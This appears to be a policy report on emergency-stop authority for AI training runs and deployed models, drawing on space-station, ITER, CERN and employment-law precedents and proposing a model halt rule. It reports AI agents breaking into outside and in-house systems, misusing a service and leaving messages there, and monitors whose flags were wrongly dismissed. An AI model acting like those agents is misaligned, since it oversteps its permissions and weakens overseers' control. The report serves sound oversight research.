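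Authority to halt the run would have helped in May only if someone had thought the traffic was serious enough to justify using it. The engineers saw the warning but, like the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, did not understand what it meant. A rule to stop the run whenever there was unexplained traffic would have removed the need to interpret it, but would also have caused many more false halts. A one-hour halt would cost $250,000, according to an earlier calculation, much less than the $4 million to $15 million that experts told Fortune OpenAI had probably spent on computing power to investigate the hack.

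Part of the problem was that OpenAI monitored only the work it considered riskiest, not every training run or test in which models used tools. Anthropic had a similar gap, because it generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and did so after the tests. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

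Human reviewers at Anthropic also wrongly dismissed some of the automated monitors' flags as false alarms, so faulty training environments stayed in use longer than they should have. During the April freeze, the company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its main training mix. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's half-hour rule depends on the same kind of judgement, so it matters that staff must show "conclusively" that an alarm is false. Staff who are tired and have already seen many false alarms may not apply that standard strictly.

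### Who allows the work to resume?

Both companies made their own decisions to restart. On 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, OpenAI resumed its largest run, which was for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it followed this rule, because it had written stricter requirements by the time it restarted and had paused much of the work that did not meet them. But some training of Astra continued throughout August. Under the framework, the same leadership decides when a model is Critical, which safeguards are adequate and whether the company has met them. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August,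 eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, it still described the update as future work.

The Hugging Face incident shows what can happen when work resumes too soon. In the months before the break-in, OpenAI rebuilt a service that its agents had been misusing and erased the messages they had left there. The misuse began again within days of the tests restarting. Operators at the Salem nuclear plant also restarted their reactor too soon in 1983.

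The end of Anthropic's April freeze was closer to a nuclear plant's review before restart. The company rebuilt its review process and required staff to recertify every repaired environment before it was used in another training run. In a separate effort that also began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set conditions each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Staff who know in advance what is required can resist pressure to return early, although the company can still change those conditions.

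Once a model is in use, the user may decide whether a paused task continues. If OpenAI's monitor pauses Astra in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the company may ask the user to review the action and then continue. In software that customers build on the model, the task stops. OpenAI warns that there will be some false halts, and asking the user makes them much less annoying. However, a user who wants the task finished has a reason to approve the action and may not recognise the danger.

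### When the government gives the order

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was probably the fastest of these large halts, counting from the decision. Perez cites a news report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order. Fable 5 was the public version of the model, with filters that sent questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it.

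A company can therefore withdraw a model within hours when an outside authority demands it. But the government never published the order or stated its exact legal basis, so the order is a poor precedent for an engineer or regulator deciding when a halt is justified. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process that Congress had written into law and that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

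In June, the government also persuaded OpenAI to delay the release of another model, GPT-5.6, which OpenAI did under protest. Perez notes that the request relied on voluntary agreements between AI companies and the government, so OpenAI could presumably have refused, with some political damage to itself. A week before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order stating that it did not authorise compulsory government approval for new models. A member of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, but it has not become law.

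European law goes further. The AI Act requires that people can interrupt high-risk AI systems with a "stop" button or something similar. It also lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the company if it refuses. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for such models agree not to proceed with a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. They are also expected to promote a healthy "risk culture", for instance by letting staff challenge decisions and surveying them anonymously to check that they feel able to raise concerns. These measures could reduce the chilling effect found at Watts Bar, but letting staff challenge a decision does not give them the authority to stop a run.

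Few governments have gone this far. Even the seven binding stop rules that Perez found do not fully specify how several organisations should coordinate a halt or what evidence they must preserve. Rules on evidence matter because engineers may want to wipe the machines quickly after an incident, and investigators will need the records.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of 1,213 incidents, and that someone did in the remaining 240 or so. This is the broadest evidence available on this question. He set the classification rules in advance and had two language models from different laboratories apply them independently, which limits the effect of one model's quirks or his own hopes on the result. The two models could still make the same mistakes, since companies train them on much of the same text.

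The four-in-five figure overstates how often people failed to stop a dangerous system, because it includes incidents in which there was nothing left to stop by the time anyone noticed, such as when a chatbot had already given someone false information. The records also start with reported harm, so they leave out cases in which an engineer halted a system before it hurt anyone. Accident investigations have the same bias. Most of the incidents involve AI systems in use, so they are weak evidence about training runs.

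### Embedded evaluators can look but not stop

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside safety assessors into the company and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise shortly afterwards. According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), Amodei said the assessors were meant to report incidents and track the companies' safety practices. He also called for companies and governments to coordinate the pace of development.

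Embedded evaluators would address a serious lack of information. OpenAI brought in the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but gave them limited data, and the investigators described their review as brief. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" because his team relied so heavily on AI to analyse what had happened. OpenAI did not involve outsiders in investigating how its agents had compromised its own systems. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, complained that the public depends on companies to investigate themselves thoroughly and report the results honestly. An evaluator permanently inside the company would have a better chance of seeing the traffic in May.

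Rosenbacke and colleagues object that such evaluators can observe and warn but cannot stop anything, and they propose a supervisor who could. Government inspectors at American nuclear plants do not normally shut down the reactor themselves, but they have influence because they report to an agency that can order the company to do so. An embedded evaluator has no such agency to report to. They could warn the company's board or the public, but could not make anyone act.

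One reasonable argument against giving evaluators stop power from the start is that an outsider may not understand why a run looks strange and would lose nothing from a false halt. However, a short halt is only a modest setback, and the company could require an internal review before extending it. A more practical worry is that a company may share less with an evaluator who can stop its work. If so, a purely advisory evaluator might see more, at least until the law requires companies to grant access.

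### What can the staff do together?

In July 2026, 1,293 employees of AI companies signed a public statement asking for an international capacity to slow the development of automated AI when necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, though both already have considerable power over the pace of their own companies' work. They may have signed because they fear that a company that slows down alone will fall behind.

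Staff began organising more actively in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A New York Times report republished by The Irish Times describes employees urging executives to pause development until better safeguards were ready. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.

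The companies had reason to hesitate, because they were preparing to sell shares to the public, Chinese competitors were close behind, and they feared that an agreement among themselves to pause might break competition law. These are objections to a long pause across the industry. A company does not need its rivals' consent to let an engineer halt one run for an hour, and the halt would hardly affect its market position.

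Employees without the authority to halt a run have to persuade an executive or go on strike. A strike by the few people who know how to run a large cluster could be powerful, but it might not stop a run quickly. Software already handles most interruptions, so a run could continue for days after its engineers walked out.

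## Who can stop work in existing multinational projects?

Fifteen countries signed the 1998 agreement that governs the International Space Station, but the crew can close a hatch to contain a toxic leak without consulting any of them. The partners agreed beforehand who would give orders in an emergency. The fusion project ITER and the physics laboratory CERN, which also belong to several states, have other ways to stop work without a vote of their members.

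### Who gives the orders on the Space Station?

The International Space Station partners' code of conduct for the crew is part of US federal regulations, as 14 CFR 1214.403 (full text in eCFR's *Part 1214—Space Flight*). It puts a flight director on the ground in charge of the mission, with one on duty at all times. The commander, who may come from any partner country, has the highest authority among the crew in orbit and works under the flight director.

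The commander may use "any reasonable and necessary means" to keep the crew safe and protect the station. This authority covers every partner's equipment and crew members, and the commander enforces safety procedures on behalf of all the partners. The commander can also change the crew's daily routine for urgent safety work without asking ground control. Anyone who objects to how the commander uses this authority raises the objection with the flight director "as soon as practicable", so the dispute can be settled after the action, as it is on a carrier's flight deck.

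Other crew members need the flight director's permission to alter or remove equipment, unless they must do it immediately to keep people or the station safe.

The partners also agree on flight rules, which set out decisions in advance. According to the code, the rules are designed to minimise discussion during the mission. This gives the partners time to settle disagreements, such as what a pressure reading means, before anyone has to act on one, even if that takes months.

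Under this arrangement, a false alarm halted work on the International Space Station on 14 January 2015. Flight controllers in Houston saw readings that could have meant ammonia was leaking from the cooling system into the American side of the station. The crew of Americans, Russians and one Italian put on masks, moved to the Russian side and closed the hatch. A faulty computer card had caused the readings, and the crew went back later that day, having lost some hours of research.

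Authority over every partner's equipment is less useful if the person who holds it cannot send that equipment commands. On 29 July 2021, the newly docked Russian module Nauka began firing its thrusters by mistake and turned the International Space Station out of position. The flight director in Houston, Zebulon Scoville, declared an emergency, but his team could not switch the thrusters off. Nauka was set up to take commands only from ground stations in Russia, and the station would not pass over one for more than an hour. Controllers used other engines to counter the turn until Nauka's thrusters stopped. A joint AI lab with data centres in several member countries could have the same problem if each country kept control of its own machines.

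The code's strongest stop rule concerns medical research on the crew. An astronaut who is the subject of an experiment may withdraw at any time without giving a reason or facing discipline. If the research would endanger the astronaut or the mission, the flight director, the commander, the crew's surgeon or a review board can each withdraw approval. Any of these decisions is final, and because nobody has the authority to restart the experiment, nobody can pressure the astronaut to resume it.

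The code does not give the same protection to someone who stops other work. Crew members who break the code may lose future flights, and those NASA provides can be fined or jailed for up to a year if they do so wilfully. A commander who orders a needless evacuation in good faith has probably not broken any rule, but would have to rely on the partners' good sense.

### Why did France hold up ITER?

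ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay for it jointly. It is an international organisation, like CERN and the United Nations. *Safety at ITER* (Poole, 2011) explains that the organisation nevertheless agreed to go through the French licensing process for nuclear sites.

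Article 14 of the ITER Agreement, which the ITER Organization quotes, requires the organisation to "observe applicable laws and regulations of the Host state" on subjects including nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and occupational health. The host is France, so the members gave a French regulator power over a project that France does not control.

The regulator, then called ASN, set several hold points, stages of construction that ITER may not begin without the regulator's approval. One covers the assembly of the tokamak, the ring-shaped machine that will contain the fusion reaction. Gilles Perrier, then ITER's head of safety and quality, explains in *Tokamak assembly hold point* (2022) that without this approval ITER could not weld together the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber at the tokamak's centre. ITER considers this welding irreversible.

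ITER asked for approval on 1 February 2021, and the regulator had a year to examine the request. In a letter of 25 January 2022, ASN (2022) refused. It gave seven reasons, of which these were the most serious:

- ITER had not shown that it could keep radiation exposure low enough, partly because it had not properly accounted for materials becoming radioactive over time.
- The radiation shielding was unfinished. Its weight would affect the structure that supports the tokamak.
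- ITER's model of the building left out recent design changes, certain extreme loads and damage that had already appeared. The base slab had come away from some of its earthquake supports, for example.
- The first two vessel sectors to arrive had the wrong dimensions, so the planned welding and inspection methods might not work.

In 2014, the regulator let ITER pour the concrete under the tokamak but required it to prove before assembly that the equipment would not be too heavy. A regulator can let a project continue with a question unanswered if the project must later stop at a set point until it answers.

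The letter also urged ITER not to do anything to the misshapen sectors that would be hard to undo. It recommended a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, before ITER applied again.

### What did the hold actually stop?

Accounts differ on whether the hold affected assembly. Perrier wrote a month after the refusal that it had not affected the assembly schedule, because ITER was still months from welding. A project presentation, *ITER Baseline* (2025), says assembly halted because of the hold, though it gives the year as 2021. ITER continued some work, and lowered the first sector into the tokamak pit in May 2022.

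The project then found a second fault, corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields around the vessel. Its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said in World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* that crews had to remove the installed module from the pit because they had to take it apart to repair the pipes. ASN, the regulator, recorded in its report for 2023 that work on the tokamak had stopped because of the two faults. The physical defects therefore probably delayed ITER more than the refusal did.

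But the hold had kept the option of taking the machine apart. If crews had already welded the sectors together, lifting one out would have been much harder. ITER might not have reached the welding by then anyway, but a hold just before an irreversible step is valuable because someone may discover a fault that nobody was looking for. In its 2022 report, the regulator, ASN, also criticized a lack of safety culture in how ITER had handled the first fault, the vessel's dimensional defects.

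ITER has resumed assembly without resolving the hold. Work restarted in September 2024 after repairs (Barabaschi, *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, 2025). Crews now plan to put all nine sectors in place before welding them together, so they can do a lot of work before they need the regulator's approval. The last sector reached the site on 2 October 2026, when six were already in the pit (OKDIARIO, *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte*, 2026).

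The regulator, which became ASNR in a 2025 merger, had still not approved the welding at the end of that year and expected a new application in 2026. Barabaschi reports that ITER had submitted the first of two required sets of documents, on radiation protection and the tokamak's supports, and planned to submit the second, on the vessel, in 2026. In April 2026, ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026) exempted the vessel from rules for pressure equipment but required ITER to include the vessel's safety requirements in its answers on the hold. So the hold was still in force more than four years after the refusal.

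ITER could not make a complete safety case for the machine's whole life, because some of the evidence will come only from running it. It now proposes to make the case in steps, with further hold points between them. The regulator, ASN, found this reasonable for an exploratory project but warned that ITER might reach a stage and then be unable to show that the next one is safe. The members would then have paid for a machine they could not fully use, which would put strong pressure on whoever had to refuse permission to continue.

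The ITER hold is a good model for decisions that can wait. No member could outvote the regulator, and ITER could not proceed just because the year had run out. But the regulator took almost the full year to say no, so its approval process was too slow to serve as an emergency stop. The regulator also needed engineers who could check ITER's calculations, and few governments yet have many people who could do the same for a training run.

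### How does CERN's collider stop itself?

CERN lies on both sides of the French-Swiss border near Geneva. Its *Tripartite agreement* with France and Switzerland is meant to ensure best practice in radiation safety, "taking into account" the two countries' laws along with European and international standards. This looser tie to national law gives CERN more room to write its own rules than ITER has.

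CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, can damage itself far too fast for a committee or even an operator. It sends two beams of protons around a 27-kilometre ring. At the design strength, each beam has 2,808 bunches of about 1.15 × 10¹¹ protons, and each proton carries about 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ joules. The energy in one beam is therefore

2,808 × (1.15 × 10¹¹) × (1.12 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 360 million joules,

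or about as much as a 400-tonne train moving at 150 kilometres an hour. If the beam went astray, it could ruin equipment in less than a thousandth of a second.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider can run only while beam-loss detectors, magnet power supplies, vacuum valves and other systems all signal that conditions are acceptable. If any of them stops signalling or loses power, the beam interlock system triggers a beam dump, in which fast magnets steer the protons out of the ring and into a large graphite block. The beam is out within about three turns of the ring, or roughly 270 microseconds.

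The operators on shift can also dump the beam by pressing a button, without a manager's approval. Each of the big experiments has its own connection to the interlock and can end the run for everyone to protect its detector. These experiments are collaborations of universities from many countries. They lose data whenever the beam stops, so they have a reason not to dump it lightly.

At CERN, a signal from one system is enough to dump the beam, whereas a reactor typically scrams only when two channels agree. CERN therefore accepts some extra false halts. Recovering from each one takes at least a couple of hours, because operators have to refill the ring and bring the beams back to full energy. For tests with a weak beam, operators can mask some of the signals. The masks stop working automatically when the beam becomes strong enough to do damage, so operators don't have to remember to remove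 them.

Software also checks the records after each dump. If the dump malfunctioned, the software blocks new beams until a specialist has investigated. The Salem nuclear plant had no such check in 1983, when it restarted with a broken automatic scram.

Even a perfect beam dump would not protect the collider from the energy stored in its magnets. On 19 September 2008, an electrical connection between two magnets failed during a test without beam. The stored energy burned a hole in their cooling system, and tonnes of helium escaped and damaged dozens of magnets. The magnets needed better protection of their own, and beams did not circulate again for 14 months.

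To protect people in the tunnel, CERN requires everyone who enters to take a key from a rack at the door, and the beam cannot start while a key is missing. A technician can therefore keep the collider off by staying inside, regardless of the schedule. For ordinary work such as lifting or welding, CERN's safety rules make managers responsible for their own areas, and its central safety unit can stop work that presents a serious and imminent danger. This arrangement resembles giving a safety officer the authority to halt work more than it resembles the offshore rule that lets everyone stop work.

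### Where can a punished employee complain?

An international organisation is usually immune from national courts, so that its host country cannot control it through those courts. A joint AI lab with this immunity could dismiss an engineer for halting a run, and the engineer might be unable to sue under any country's anti-retaliation law.

The leading European case involved two British programmers, Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy. They worked at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany, for outside companies that hired them out to the agency. The agency stopped using them at the end of 1990. They sued it in a German labour court, arguing that German law on temporary workers had made them its employees. The German courts held that the agency was immune.

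In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Germany had not violated the two workers' right to a court. It thought they had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights, since they could have tried the European Space Agency's internal appeals board or claimed damages from the companies that had hired them out.

The judgment gives a joint lab a reason to set up a fair appeals body, since a national court might otherwise be less willing to respect its immunity. But it protects workers only weakly, because the agency's appeals board was for staff and it was doubtful that Waite and Kennedy qualified. In a 2013 case about UN peacekeepers at Srebrenica, the same court added that immunity can stand even when people have no other way to bring their claim.

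CERN and ITER staff can appeal internally and then go to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva. The tribunal serves about 60 organisations. Staff must file within 90 days of the final internal decision. The tribunal can cancel a dismissal, order the organisation to take the person back or award money. An employee who claims that a decision was a reprisal generally has to prove it, whereas an American nuclear worker only has to show that a safety report contributed to the decision.

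The best-known retaliation cases before international tribunals concern corruption and politics rather than safety. James Wasserstrom, an American who worked for the UN in Kosovo, reported suspected corruption in 2007. UN investigators then searched his home and car, and the UN's ethics office found that this was not retaliation. A UN tribunal ruled in his favor in 2012 and later awarded him $65,000. The UN's appeals tribunal overturned the ruling in 2014 because the ethics office only makes recommendations, which staff cannot challenge before the tribunal. An appeals body for people who halt training runs would need the power to review every step that could leave a complaint unanswered.

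Member governments may themselves want an official removed. In 2002 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted to dismiss its head, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States. The ILO tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful because international officials must be protected from political pressure. It awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in damages, but by then someone else had his job.

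National safety law can still protect staff if the founding treaty applies it. Article 14 of ITER's treaty covers occupational health and safety, so ITER's staff may have the French right to withdraw, without losing pay, from work that they reasonably believe puts them in serious and imminent danger. But this right only lets employees refuse their own work, and if ITER punished someone for using it, that person would probably still have to go to the ILO tribunal instead of a French court.

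### What do seconded staff risk?

Many people on multinational projects are employed by other organizations. Astronauts remain employees of their home agencies, or of whoever else sent them. Most scientists who use CERN belong to universities around the world, and ITER's members can lend it staff. A joint AI lab would probably also borrow engineers from companies and government laboratories, since they employ most of the people who know how to train the largest models.

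A seconded engineer who halts a run has to think about two employers. The joint lab can promise not to punish them, but their home employer can recall them early, pass them over for promotion or never send them abroad again. The ILO tribunal could not review those decisions, because it hears complaints only against the organisations it serves. A national court could, but the law might not protect what the engineer did at another institution. The risk is greater if the home employer is a government that wants the project to go faster, or an AI company that expects to use the results.

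The ITER Agreement tries to limit this influence by forbidding staff to take instructions from any government. The rule would apply if a minister phoned an engineer and told them to let a run continue, but it would do little to protect the engineer from being passed over for promotion two years later.

Staff who do the same work can also have very different rights. At the Joint European Torus, an earlier fusion experiment near Oxford, British staff stayed on contracts with the UK Atomic Energy Authority while colleagues from other countries had better-paid European contracts. The British staff fought over this in the European courts for years. Their dispute was about pay, but a similar difference in contracts could leave some control-room engineers afraid to call a halt when colleagues doing the same job could do so safely.

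## Could engineers in a joint AI lab be given authority to halt on their own?

A joint AI lab could probably let its engineers halt a training run on their own, if each halt is short and other people decide how it ends. Nobody seems to have published a full rule for this, but three proposals cover parts of it. They deal with a government project, private companies and models already in use.

### What have people proposed?

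In her plan for a US government project, Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a run, however junior. The halt would go through these steps:

1. The engineer tells a point of contact, the only other person needed to carry out the halt. Senior staff take turns in this role and stay away from the model while they hold it, so that it cannot talk them out of acting.
2. Within the hour, the engineer sends a written justification to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams.
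3. If the threat seems credible, the board and a senior official of the executive branch hear about it within several more hours. The longer the halt lasts, the more senior the person who must approve it.
4. If nobody settles the problem lower down, the board decides whether to resume training or extend the halt. Before training resumes, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing would not pose intolerable risks.

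The President could also order a halt, but only through the same point of contact. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks for security, so nobody could shut them down remotely.

She also describes a weaker version, in case the project fears sabotage disguised as a safety concern. Staff would send a pause request to the compliance or risk monitoring team, which would have to review it within a short period. Whether this is fast enough depends on how quickly an AI system could get out of control, which nobody knows. She concludes that the most cautious policy is to give all staff immediate authority, and that requiring senior approval after an hour would reduce the risk of sabotage.

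Rosenbacke and colleagues want to place an independent outside supervisor in each leading AI company. The supervisor would have an employee's access and could block the company from starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment. The companies would pay into a common fund, so that no company paid its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the company's board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. For a later stage, they suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, a fast right of appeal, and a published record of who overrode a stop and why.

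None of the supervisor's three powers would halt a run already under way inside its test environment. An engineer who saw something alarming on the tenth day of training would have to persuade the supervisor to use the emergency stop, if it covered such a case. A supervisor is better suited to planned decisions, such as whether to start a run. A laboratory could have both a supervisor and engineers with halt authority.

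For deployed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies consider letting any of several parties shut a model down, but they leave open who those parties should be. They mention Toyota's cord and Amazon, where customer service staff can pull a product from sale after reports of defects. They want people to use the stop whenever it is needed and only then, but a rule that makes necessary halts easier will usually make needless ones easier too.

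### What changes when several states own the laboratory?

In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, Congress gives the board its powers and the president can order a halt. A joint lab's founding treaty would have to establish the board's powers and who can order a halt, and the member governments would have to decide whether any one of them could do so alone.

South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown of an AI system to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is scattered across the government and no institution exists to carry it out. If ten governments each had this power over one laboratory, they would have the same problem. Worse, each might have its own reasons for stopping the work.

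A veto over halts would be dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that lets a technical body make decisions quickly but lets any member of an executive council veto them. The council would initially consist of the United States and China. If a joint lab copied this arrangement for halts, a single government could restart a dangerous run by vetoing the decision to stop it.

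The voting rule for restarts determines how easily governments can obstruct the work. Suppose ten states each have one vote on the board. If a restart requires all ten votes, one government can keep the run halted. If it requires a two-thirds majority, four governments can block it, and if it requires a simple majority, five can. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends simple majorities for low-risk, reversible decisions and larger majorities for decisions that may be impossible to undo. A joint lab could therefore require a simple majority if staff had found and fixed the cause of a halt, and two-thirds if they had not.

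The halt also has to work in every country where the lab has computers. The Space Station's controllers could not switch off the Nauka module's thrusters because only Russian ground stations could send it commands. Perez proposes a legal duty to keep a working means of stopping an AI system at each place where someone could halt it. For a joint lab, this would mean having a trained person at every data centre who must carry out a halt without first asking the host government.

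The member governments should all hear about a serious halt at the same time, because a government that learns of it late may suspect the others of hiding something. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to its top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for such news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department's drills now aim for under ten minutes.

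### A model rule

The table sets out a rule that a joint lab could adopt, with separate answers for training and deployment.

| Question | Training run | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop? | Any member of the technical staff, including contractors and seconded staff, and any embedded evaluator. They tell a duty officer, who must act at once. | Any one person on the safety or operations shift may restrict the model. One person from each team must agree to withdraw it completely. |
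| On what sign? | A listed event, such as traffic to an unapproved address or a failure of the monitoring. Otherwise, behaviour that the person cannot explain and thinks could do harm. | Evidence that the model is causing or enabling serious harm, or that users have got around its safeguards. |
| What exactly stops? | The whole run, at every site. Staff cut outside access, stop the copies that are acting, stop the learning, lock the checkpoints and keep the records. | The least that will end the harm, from one account or tool to the whole service. Hospitals and other listed users switch to a prepared fallback. |
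| Who may restart? | In the first hour, the duty officer and a safety reviewer from another member state, if both agree. For the rest of the first day, the head of risk monitoring. After that, the board. | The head of risk monitoring if the model was only restricted. The board if it was withdrawn, with access returning in stages. |
| What protects the person? | Neither the laboratory nor the home employer may punish a halt called in good faith. An outside body conducts any inquiry into the person's conduct. | The same. |

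More people are allowed to stop a training run than to withdraw a deployed model, because stopping a run by mistake mostly wastes money, while withdrawing a model by mistake could harm people who rely on it. But anyone on shift can restrict a deployed model immediately, for example by cutting off its internet access.

The duty officer must halt the run when an engineer calls for it. If the officer could refuse, the engineer would only be able to recommend a halt. A single officer could be asleep, ill or out of reach, so the laboratory would also need a second officer on duty and a rule that the engineer may give the command directly if neither answers within two minutes.

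The hardest choice is whether a halted run should resume if nobody makes a decision. Hastings-Woodhouse requires senior approval to extend a halt, and Rosenbacke and colleagues let only an independent body extend an emergency stop. Both proposals seem to let the run resume if nobody extends the halt before the initial period ends. This limits the damage a saboteur can do, but a dangerous run could restart because a manager missed a phone call. Under the model rule, the run stays halted until someone with restart authority allows it to resume. An eight-hour wait for that person would cost $2 million at the earlier example's rate of $250,000 an hour. A laboratory could keep such delays rare by having someone with restart authority on call at all times.

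### From the first alarm to the restart

In this hypothetical case, a joint lab is training a model by reinforcement learning on 100,000 accelerators at three sites, and its staff already use an earlier checkpoint to write code.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 02:10 | Monitoring software detects that several copies of the model have sent data to an unapproved address. It cuts off those copies and alerts the engineer on shift. |
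| 02:14 | The engineer finds similar traffic from other copies, cannot explain it and calls the duty officer. |
| 02:16 | The officer confirms her identity and orders the halt. Staff at all three sites cut outside access and stop the copies, then save a checkpoint and stop the learning. |
| 02:40 | Someone on the operations shift takes internet access away from the earlier checkpoint, in case it behaves in the same way. |
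| 03:00 | The engineer files a one-page report. The officer and a safety reviewer from another member state cannot show that the traffic was harmless, so the halt continues. |
| 03:16 | The head of risk monitoring takes over, and every member government receives the same message. |
| 11:00 | Investigators find that the copies had used a faulty gateway to look up answers to their training tasks. They find no sign of a break-in. |
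| Wednesday, 02:16 | Restart authority passes to the board. Staff repair the gateway and test it during the day. |
| Thursday, 10:00 | The board hears the safety case and votes seven to three to restart. |
| 11:16 | The run resumes from a checkpoint saved six hours before the first bad traffic. |

The run is idle for 57 hours and then has to repeat six hours of training. Those 63 hours cost about $15.75 million at $250,000 an hour. The engineer's own decision accounts for only the first hour, or $250,000. Her seniors decide on the rest after seeing her evidence.

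Suppose instead that the address belonged to a new supplier that someone had forgotten to add to the approved list. The officer and the reviewer could confirm this and lift the halt by 03:01, after 45 minutes and at a cost of under $200,000.

The response was weakest in its first six minutes. The software stopped the copies it had recognised, but the others kept their outside access until the officer gave the order. If they had been attacking another company, six minutes might have been enough to do damage. The laboratory could let the software cut all outside access as soon as several copies misbehave together, and leave the engineer to decide whether to halt the run.

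Three governments voted against the restart at the board meeting, but they could not block it because staff had found and fixed the cause. If the investigation had failed, the restart would have needed seven votes, and one more vote against it would have kept the run halted.

### How often would 500 people halt a run by mistake?

Even an honest, competent engineer can wrongly halt a run, and the more people who have the authority to do so, the more likely it is that at least one of them will. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises whenever each member of a group can act alone on something that affects everyone, even if they all want what is best for the group.

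Imagine that several people each estimate the value of an action and take it if their estimate is positive. The action is actually harmful, but some people overestimate it. If each person has a probability *p* of making that mistake, and *N* people judge independently, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In one of the paper's examples, each person has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking that a harmful action is worthwhile. With four people, the chance that somebody takes it is about 50 percent, because the most optimistic person's judgment determines whether it happens.

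Needless halts are the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare such cases to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the rest support.

Suppose that 500 people in a joint lab each have a 0.1 percent chance of calling a false halt in any week. The chance of at least one that week is

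1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39 percent.

On average there would be 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 false halts a week, or 26 a year. At $250,000 an idle hour, one-hour halts would cost an average of $125,000 a week, about 0.3 percent of the $42 million weekly rent for the accelerators in the same example. Day-long halts would cost an average of $3 million a week, or about 7 percent of the rent. A laboratory can therefore tolerate many false halts if it resolves them quickly.

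The lab could also give the authority to fewer people. With 50 people instead of 500, the chance of a false halt falls to about 5 percent a week, but fewer people can act on a real danger. Suppose each person who sees the danger has a 10 percent chance of halting the run. If twenty people see it, the chance that at least one halts the run is about 88 percent.

This calculation assumes that the twenty people decide independently, but people in a group often don't. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Giving more people the authority to halt helps less than calculated if they all wait for someone else to act first.

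Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. People can share their evidence before acting, demand stronger evidence because they know that others could act too, or defer to the group, for example by accepting a majority vote. An engineer who followed the second remedy would reason that the run was probably safe, because hundreds of colleagues could have halted it and had not. This reasoning makes sense if the colleagues saw the same warning, but not if they were asleep or looking at other screens.

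The model rule lets the engineer act alone at first and applies the other remedies afterwards, by having the engineer share the evidence within the hour and a group make the final decision. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder for actions that people can undo, although undoing them still wastes resources and the problem may go unnoticed for a while. Staff can undo a one-hour halt almost completely.

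A good objection to the paper's advice is that many people who acted alone against their colleagues' wishes now seem to have been right. The paper's example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. The paper replies that such successes may be more memorable than the failures. It also accepts that if people are already too reluctant to act alone, the curse can bring a group closer to the right amount of independent action. People may well be too reluctant to make emergency stops, since pilots and refinery workers so often fail to use the authority they have.

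The curse is a much bigger worry for restarts. Suppose any of ten managers could restart a dangerous run alone, and each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it was safe. The chance that at least one would restart it is about 40 percent. A laboratory that lets many people stop a run should therefore require several people to agree before restarting it.

### AI has no agreed measure of danger

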